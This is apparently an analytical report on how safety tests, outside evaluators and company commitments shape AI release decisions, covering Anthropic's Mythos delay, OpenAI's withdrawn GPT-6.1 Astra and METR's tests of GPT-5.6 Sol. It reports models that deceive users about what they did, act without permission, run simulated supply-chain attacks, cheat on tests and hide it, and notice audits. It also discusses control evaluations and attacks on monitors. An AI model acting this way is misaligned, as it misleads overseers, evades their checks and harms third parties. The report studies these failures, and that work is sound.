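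Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public is the most expensive delay that any company has claimed. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) summarises Amodei's account of it, which he posted in October. Anthropic had trained a model of the Mythos class by February. The safeguards against misuse for hacking were not ready, so Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. It released a model of this class to the public in June, when the safeguards were in place. Amodei says the delay gave many companies a head start in defending against AI with strong hacking abilities.

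He also wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. In a later essay, according to WPXI, he said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a four-month delay could use up an entire lead. This counts against the idea that the delay was only publicity, since a company can look careful while giving up much less of its lead.

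The four-month delay probably overstates what Anthropic gave up, though. Amodei counted from the end of training, and any large model needs some weeks of testing and preparation before public release. If that normally takes six weeks, safety concerns added about two and a half months. A very large model is also expensive to run, so serving only a few partners may have freed chips for other uses. Anthropic could also keep using the model for its own work, so it lost only public sales during those months.

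Despite the restrictions, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the April announcement, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post by a programmer who uses these models daily.

Anthropic based the decision on its own tests and judgement. Hatheway wrote in May that people regarded the decision as an attempt to be responsible, but that it also showed how much the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. A different chief executive with the same test results might have released the model in February. The tests revealed the danger, but they affected the release only because the people in charge chose to act on them, which is a strong objection to treating the case as a success for evaluation in general.

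Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy researcher who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions over the previous year as evidence that it only wanted to win the race to superintelligence. The list included a $500 billion purchase of computing power, a team to design its own chips and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Calvin thought that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed. Amodei responded with nine decisions of his own that had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also mentioned turning away companies under Chinese control.

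The two lists are compatible. A company can make a real sacrifice by holding back one model while racing in every other respect, and a count of nine against nine doesn't settle anything. Calvin's comparison with OpenAI is more useful, because readers can use it to check for favouritism. They should judge Anthropic's four months and OpenAI's withdrawal of a model by the same standard, both when giving credit and when looking for convenient reasons behind the decision.

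### GPT-6 Astra and the UK institute's late findings

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities are fairly easy to attribute to the company's own tests, because the test results came before the decision and the framework had already specified the consequence. Fear of lawsuits or regulation may also have contributed, particularly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have responded to that fear with a vaguer promise to be careful.

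The UK institute had also tested Astra before release, but published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the intended victims will later install. The attacks took place in a simulation. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off.

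These results are the opposite of those from OpenAI's own alignment test, in which Astra had done far better than Sol. Both can be accurate, since the tasks were different. But a customer who read only OpenAI's documents in early September would have concluded that Astra was much less inclined than Sol to attack things it shouldn't, a conclusion the institute's findings cast doubt on.

The publication date doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of the findings. It may have known about them before release and decided that its classifiers were an adequate answer, in which case the institute informed the decision without visibly changing it. Or it may have learned of them too late to act on them. Either way, outsiders could not use the findings to argue about the release until customers already had the model.

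### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Mint republished the Journal's article as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, and Reuters repeated the news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

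Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 deceived users about what it had or hadn't done more often than its predecessor. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. GPT-6.1 was less lazy but overstepped its limits more.

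This is the clearest public case of a company withdrawing a nearly finished model because of a test. OpenAI's own researchers found the problem before the release, and customers never got that version. The case contradicts the broad view that companies will release anything profitable whatever their safety staff report, though not Alfour's narrower claim, because the tests were internal.

The timing allows other explanations for the delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure to accept responsibility for their models. OpenAI had also just paused training after an agent escaped. Showing restraint publicly therefore helped the company more that week than it would have in June.

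But the announcement also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. Withdrawing a model just before the natural time to sell it seems a strange way to seek publicity. A better alternative explanation is that GPT-6.1 was a worse product. Customers who give an agent a long job want to know what it really did and don't want it using tools they never approved, so OpenAI might have withheld the model even if it cared only about customers. This makes the case weaker evidence that safety tests override commercial interests, though the tests still caught the fault.

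Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. OpenAI may always have planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, in which case withdrawing GPT-6.1 left a gap in its releases but didn't slow the company's progress.

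InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is again at the Critical level for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests. Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity gives GPT-6.2's results on deception or on staying within its instructions, which would show whether OpenAI had corrected the faults or only picked a better time to release.

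Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Competition may explain the timing of GPT-6.2's release, but it would also have been a reason to release GPT-6.1.

### What is known about Meta's delay

The evidence from Meta is much weaker. In September 2026, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed one of its Muse models for safety and security reasons. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and it helped his argument by implying that companies already slow down on their own when they have to.

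He may well have been telling the truth. Muse had broken into another company's systems during testing, which would be an obvious reason to wait. But it is unclear which result caused the delay, how long it lasted, and whether the model Meta eventually prepared was any different, so the delay can't count as evidence for either side.

### Thresholds lead to safeguards, bad behaviour to withdrawal

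In these cases, release decisions differed depending on whether tests found dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. When Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached or came close to a threshold of dangerous ability, their developers added safeguards and released them. Anthropic took longer to release Mythos Preview to the public because it waited for safeguards, but it didn't cancel the model. Developers kept a version from customers altogether in two cases, the early Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra, and in both the tests had found bad behaviour.

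This is partly because safety frameworks allow a release once the required precautions are ready. A developer can also correct a model's behaviour with further training and keep most of its abilities. Removing a dangerous ability is harder, because criminals and software owners use the same skill to find flaws.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the ability and fix the bad behaviour, because customers want the first and dislike the second. Capability evaluations therefore seem to affect how companies release a model much more than whether they release it, so they are of little use to a critic who wants some models never to exist. A conditional release may still avoid much of the harm if the safeguards work.

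These cases, including only two withdrawals, are too few to establish a general rule. The pattern would be weaker if a company permanently abandoned a model because it was too good at biology, or released one its own testers had found deceptive.

### How much a convenient date proves

The blog Tech Trenches argues that AI companies' warnings and delays in 2026 kept coinciding with product launches or fundraising. Anthropic published an essay about AI building itself three days after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger admits he can't prove anyone planned these dates.

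A safety announcement can easily fall near an important business event by chance. Suppose a company has twelve such events a year, spread evenly, and somebody counts any announcement within seven days of one. Each event then covers 15 days, so together they cover 180 of the year's 365, and an announcement on a random day would have a 49% chance of looking suspicious. Large AI companies now launch products, raise money and meet governments so often that almost any safety decision will fall near one of these events.

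Whether the event favoured releasing or delaying the model is more informative. OpenAI had a conference at which it could have launched GPT-6.1, so the date makes its explanation more believable. Anthropic's latest delay is harder to judge. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed the general release of some of its most advanced models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the reason is that Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse must first improve. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

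The rise in Anthropic's shares that day is weak evidence that investors expected the delays to cost little. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliged some funds to buy. The blogger objects that Anthropic's newest commercial products all arrived on schedule while it held back models that outsiders can't see. That is a fair point, but outsiders who can't see the models also can't tell whether Anthropic held back something valuable, so the objection gives them more reason to be unsure about the delay than to disbelieve it.

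Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that companies should be forbidden to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Withholding a model would then also delay its successor, which would set the company back further and so make its decision to delay more credible. But the rule would also give a company with a bad test result a stronger reason to release the model anyway, to start the 90 days.

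### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on test results concerns companies' promises to act on them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company, at least on paper, to pausing if a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold and the required precautions were not ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar provision to its own framework in April 2025, which allows it to relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

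A serious argument for these conditions is that if a careful company stops alone, it may lose customers, staff and influence to less careful rivals, and the world may be no safer. A company that expects this will either break an unconditional promise to stop or keep it to no purpose. It is arguably more honest for the company to admit in advance that it will take its competitors into account.

On the other hand, the new policy exempts the situation in which an unconditional promise would have mattered most. A company most wants to ignore a bad result when rivals are close, while a company that is far ahead may wait even without a promise. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exemption might apply much of the time, depending on what Anthropic considers a significant lead.

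The history of Mythos fits both views. Anthropic had trained the model by the month it removed the pledge, and then withheld the model from the public for much longer than most companies would have liked. This suggests that the company can show restraint without a binding rule. But according to Amodei, Anthropic had a lead of several months at the time, and its new policy still expects restraint when it has such a lead. The case is therefore poor evidence of what the company would do with the same test results if it were behind.

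After the change, a test result no longer determines a company's response by itself. A company could treat two identical models differently depending on what a rival released the week before. An evaluator who reports that a model has crossed a threshold can't tell the public what will happen next, because that depends partly on the company's private judgement about its competitors.

### Short tests and late reports

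A test also can't affect a decision if evaluators don't have time to finish it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for o3. METR also wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

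OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can mark, such as hacking tasks, which can run thousands of times overnight. It is less plausible for trials in which people learn to use a model over several weeks, or for work that depends on testers noticing something nobody had thought to look for. If half of a model's dangerous abilities take testers more than two months to find, a week of automated testing will probably miss most of those, however many tasks it includes.

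Faster testing can also reduce a test that might have delayed a release to a formality. Suppose testers report a problem two days before an announced release. Postponing would disappoint customers and require the company to admit a fault, whereas a month earlier it would only have had to rearrange some work. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can still pull a model shortly before launch, but it was front-page news because such withdrawals are rare.

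Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best known case of a late safety report. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety document for it on 16 April, 22 days later. The document was short and gave few details. Google said the March version was experimental. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company in an open letter of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honouring them.

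Although the report was late, Google may have completed all the tests before March, and they may have affected the release in ways it never described. But nobody outside Google could check the results while the decision was still open. In a fuller technical report in June, Google stated that the model had reached an early-warning level for hacking, below the level at which its framework calls for stronger precautions. This would have been useful for outsiders to know when millions of people were starting to use the model.

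OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. That reasoning is defensible, since a weaker model adds little danger. But OpenAI itself decided which models were advanced enough to need a report, so readers could not tell from a missing report whether the tests had gone well.

### What outsiders don't see

The public record leaves out many decisions. Journalists write about it when a company delays a model and explains why, but if engineers find and fix a fault before the public has heard of the model, there is no delay to report. Business Standard notes that internal tests let developers find weaknesses during training and change their safety measures before release. The public rarely learns when such tests succeed, or when a company releases a model despite a bad result, which it has strong reason to keep quiet about.

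Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026 but announced it in April, and Amodei did not fully explain the delay until October. A list of known delays made in March would have left out the one he now considers his company's most expensive.

Cases that never become public can change the conclusion about how often test results affect release decisions. Suppose an industry trains 40 models in a year and tests find a serious problem in 12. Companies might openly withdraw two of the 12, quietly repair nine and release one with the problem. Or they might openly withdraw two, quietly repair one and release nine with the problem. The public sees two withdrawals and 38 releases either way, but test results changed 11 of the 12 decisions (92%) in the first scenario and only three (25%) in the second.

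Each side tends to overlook the unpublicized cases that would weaken its argument. Alfour's list of known cases would be nearly as short even if outside tests often led companies to fix problems without announcing it. One famous withdrawal, such as the one OpenAI can now cite, doesn't show how many other warnings a company overruled.

Outsiders sometimes learn that a company overruled a warning because the release went wrong in public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised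 to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI may have kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, since it stopped the launch because of deception and overreach even though the model was more capable. It would be encouraging if the company had learned from its mistake. But we know about the earlier warning only because millions of users noticed the flattery. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly more willing to hide its mistakes, and the same testers had felt uneasy about it, the public would probably never have heard about their objection.

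The record is also biased towards internal tests. A company that announces a delay will naturally credit its own safety team, and outside evaluators may have signed agreements that prevent them from describing what they advised. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 is public because Anthropic chose to publish it, and we don't know how often evaluators have given similar advice that nobody published.

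### Records that would settle the matter

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original planned date for training its next model, or will see the day training begins. Most planned release dates are also hidden from outsiders. A company could solve this by filing its plans with a regulator or another trusted outsider before testing starts. The plans would list the intended release date, the tests, the results that would count as bad and what the company would do about them. They could stay sealed until some months after the company released or abandoned the model, to protect commercial secrets.

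Medicine has a similar system, in which researchers register a clinical trial before it begins. This makes it harder to publish the favourable trials and leave out the others. For AI, the most useful part would be the complete list of models, because readers who saw a list of 40 models with 12 bad results could immediately tell which of the two imaginary industries above it came from.

The published record should also state which version each test was run on and the date each person learned the result. If Anthropic's staff had noted the early Opus 4's deceptions two weeks before Apollo reported them, Apollo would deserve less credit for the correction than if they had noted them the day after. Evaluators should be free to publish their own advice when the model comes out, including advice the company rejected. Legal penalties for false statements would also help. Even Tech Trenches believes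 Anthropic postponed its training, because the company had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Dates and lists would still not show what a company would have decided without the outside test. To show that, the company's leaders could write down, before opening an evaluator's report, whether they intended to release the model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. After reading the report, they would record their final decision, and the evaluator would keep both documents. If a company did this for 20 models and the two decisions differed for six, outsiders would know that the reports had affected those six releases and could read what had changed. If the decisions never differed, the company would have trouble claiming that outside evaluators restrain it.

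## What the tests can show and how free the evaluators are

Outside evaluators can improve a release decision only if their tests are sound and they are free to report what they find. Even honest, skilled evaluators have trouble meeting both conditions.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a test computer, the testers know that it can, but if it doesn't, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts they gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes test results as lower bounds on ability. Its best example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, which are common programming faults that let an attacker write to memory that should be out of reach. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. A Google project called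 Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several.

Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails a hacking task 100 times out of 100, the testers can be fairly confident that its success rate is below 3%, but only with the tools they used. Repeating the original test would not have raised the result from 5% to 71%. Even a 3% success rate would give an attacker who tried 100 times a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

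To assess the risk of misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because a developer can give testers advantages such as a version without safety training. But these advantages disappear if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it, and few testers could match the hackers of a large state. A misaligned model acting by itself is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no human has been able to bring out.

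Companies also want a warning before a dangerous ability appears, so they test for an easier "precursor" ability. If the present model lacks the precursor, they assume that somewhat larger models are safe. Suppose a company repeats the test each time it doubles the computing power it uses for training. If the dangerous ability needs only 1.5 times as much computing power as the precursor, a model can lack both at one test and have both at the next. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two abilities might appear together, because the same improvement could cause both.

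Some of these limits have eased since 2024. For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's unedited chain of thought, neither of which is available to ordinary criminals. But even with better access, the tests give only a lower bound, because testers still can't tell whether another method would have succeeded. Forecasting also remains poor, at least for behaviour, since Anthropic's audits did not foresee the break-ins of 2026.

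### The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the argument companies had been using to justify releases. If a model can't do well on a biology quiz, it presumably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, so it is safe to release. Strictly speaking, this argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, which tests can't supply. It was still convincing when models were so weak that no plausible improvement in tools would have made them dangerous.

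However, there were fewer and fewer tests that models still failed. They reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of skills useful in biology laboratories, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments", which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm, "will fail over the next year".

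He was roughly right about biology. Within about six months, Anthropic (with Claude Opus 4) and OpenAI (with ChatGPT agent) had stopped relying on the argument and added safeguards instead. For hacking, the argument lasted until models such as GPT-6 Astra showed they were capable of it. For the largest dangers, it was still in use in June 2026, when METR wrote that limited ability did more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

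Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies would instead have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely. Evaluators would then test the safeguards as well as the model. Shlegeris compares his version of this test, the control evaluation, to security at a bank, which assumes that some tellers are thieves and makes it hard for them to steal. In the test, people play the part of a model trying to get past the safeguards. According to METR, one of its employees did something similar at Anthropic in early 2026, spending three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and finding several new vulnerabilities.

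Tests of safeguards are one-sided in the same way as tests of ability. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a failed one proves only that these attackers found none in the time they had. Three weeks is short compared with the months that a company may use a model. Chan said in early 2025 that the field was "not at all" ready to depend on such tests, but the companies began to depend on them that summer.

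### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. Task length is the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

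When METR tested Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored these attempts. The headlines in the last column are invented:

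| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Headline it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | OpenAI's new model falls behind Claude Mythos |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | AI can now do nearly two weeks' work alone |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | AI completes projects that take people seven weeks |

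The way evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, it has solved 30%, so its horizon is below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it has solved 80%, so its horizon is above 40 hours. If the evaluators exclude the five tasks it cheated on, it has solved three of five, or 60%, but five results are too few to trust.

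None of these rules is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure implies that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, when it may have cheated because it was easier. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming skill that it may lack, although some of the cheating shows skill of another kind. Leaving cheats out removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

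METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, and the journalists mostly respected this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* mentioned the uncertainty in its title, as did eWeek's article. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* focused on the cheating instead, and its full headline compared Sol with every earlier model, which went slightly beyond METR's claim. But a company that wanted to impress investors could have quoted the 270 hours, and a sceptic the 11.3 hours, and both could truthfully have cited METR.

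METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Since its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depended partly on OpenAI, which developed the model and shared those scores with METR.

### How much an alignment audit proves

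A model may also recognise an alignment audit as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without mentioning it, which would be worse. Evaluators can't tell which from the model's written reasoning.

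METR found Sol's bad behaviour reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported that the model cheated and concealed things. METR thought the company would therefore probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. Expecting OpenAI to catch worse faults is sensible if they are about as easy to notice as minor ones, but less so if a model that is clumsy about cheating on a programming task can be careful about something more important to its goals.

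In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging for audits with deep access but discouraging for the conversation-only audits that outsiders have usually been able to do. However, the experiment tested only one fault, and the teams knew there was something to find.

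Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. But he also said there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it for the sake of some distant goal. Redwood plans for models that scheme against their developers, so it has no obvious reason to play down the danger. That second claim is about current models, however, and a new training method could make it out of date.

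In a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard summarises, Anthropic criticised a more ordinary weakness, that many safety tests judge a model on one answer to one question. In Anthropic's example, a user pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a partner with money and gradually obtains a plan for a romance scam, although each question looks harmless. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 2% of the time would pass 98% of single-question tests, but it would have a 33% chance of going wrong at least once in a conversation of 20 answers. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any answer is unacceptable.

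There are so many of these conversations that another AI usually has to mark them. Anthropic acknowledges that these AI judges favour long answers and models from their own company, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In an Anthropic test, a model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging proposals is different from marking conversations, but the result gives little reason for confidence in automated audits.

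OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by giving a new model requests that real users had sent to an older one. According to Transformer, on programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to about once in 400 tasks. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks could expect 2,500 cases, yet an auditor who checked 200 tasks would have a 61% chance of finding none.

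### Access and the right to publish

METR has warned for years against expecting too much of it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were informal and that it had no formal commitments of access. Access since then has often been late and brief. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed this itself and reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also tests models, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and was leading the non-profit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

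Developers have also had power over what evaluators publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR's informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. METR's earlier post on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried a similar notice.

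This is close to Alfour's complaint, and it comes from the evaluator itself. However, evaluators do sometimes publish results that a company won't like. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey had too few participants and badly framed questions. METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports since publishing this criticism.

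One unfavourable review shows that criticism is possible, but not how often evaluators have softened a sentence to avoid an argument or chosen not to test something because the company would object. Because evaluators may censor themselves in these ways, a company with a right of veto may never need to use it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access would let them watch a model during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

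Anthropic has since given METR more access and freedom than any other evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees had offices and hardware at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove passages in a few narrow categories. METR can then object publicly without revealing what the passages said. SecureBio, by contrast, is in the lowest of three tiers, where an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish.

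These terms were better than the ones the companies first wanted. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since METR works with several competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

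OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether models subvert that control in tests or in use inside the company, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and reward hacking.

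The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but denied that OpenAI had kept Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. Under the terms quoted there, Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

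In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that nobody would be able to read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's people must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

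A narrow assignment can be useful, because four months spent on one question may produce a more reliable answer than a general review of the company. But evaluators who are allowed to see only what they request can't easily find a problem they have never heard of, and an employee who has to speak through an approved channel may decide not to mention it.

### Money and personal ties

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Its money comes from donors, who pledged around $71 million in six months of 2026, which makes it less dependent on any one company's money. It still depends on AI companies for access to their models. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* web page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has disclosed that both the access and the free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms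 with AI companies.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. NPR found another conflict of interest, because Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote the use of its products. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than its evaluation fees. Clubic reports that Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude financial dependence on the company. As a paid contractor with a second commercial interest, Accenture seems not to meet them, unless the sums are trivial for a firm of its size.

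Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also ambiguous. It will publish some of what it learns, but it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs and improve safety, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but people who help repair a system are badly placed to judge it afterwards.

Personal ties have attracted even more attention. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR has disclosed that it shares an office building with some staff of AI companies, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company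 employees. It says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

Some overlap between evaluators and AI companies is unavoidable at present. The head of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety as well as AI, said that people with enough expertise have probably come into contact with the companies. Disclosing these ties helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the bias. Universities and government institutes could provide evaluators who have fewer ties to the companies, if they could pay people enough to stay.

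### What financial auditors are not allowed to do

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it as a consultant, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001. According to the paper, research on auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias auditors towards conclusions that suit management.

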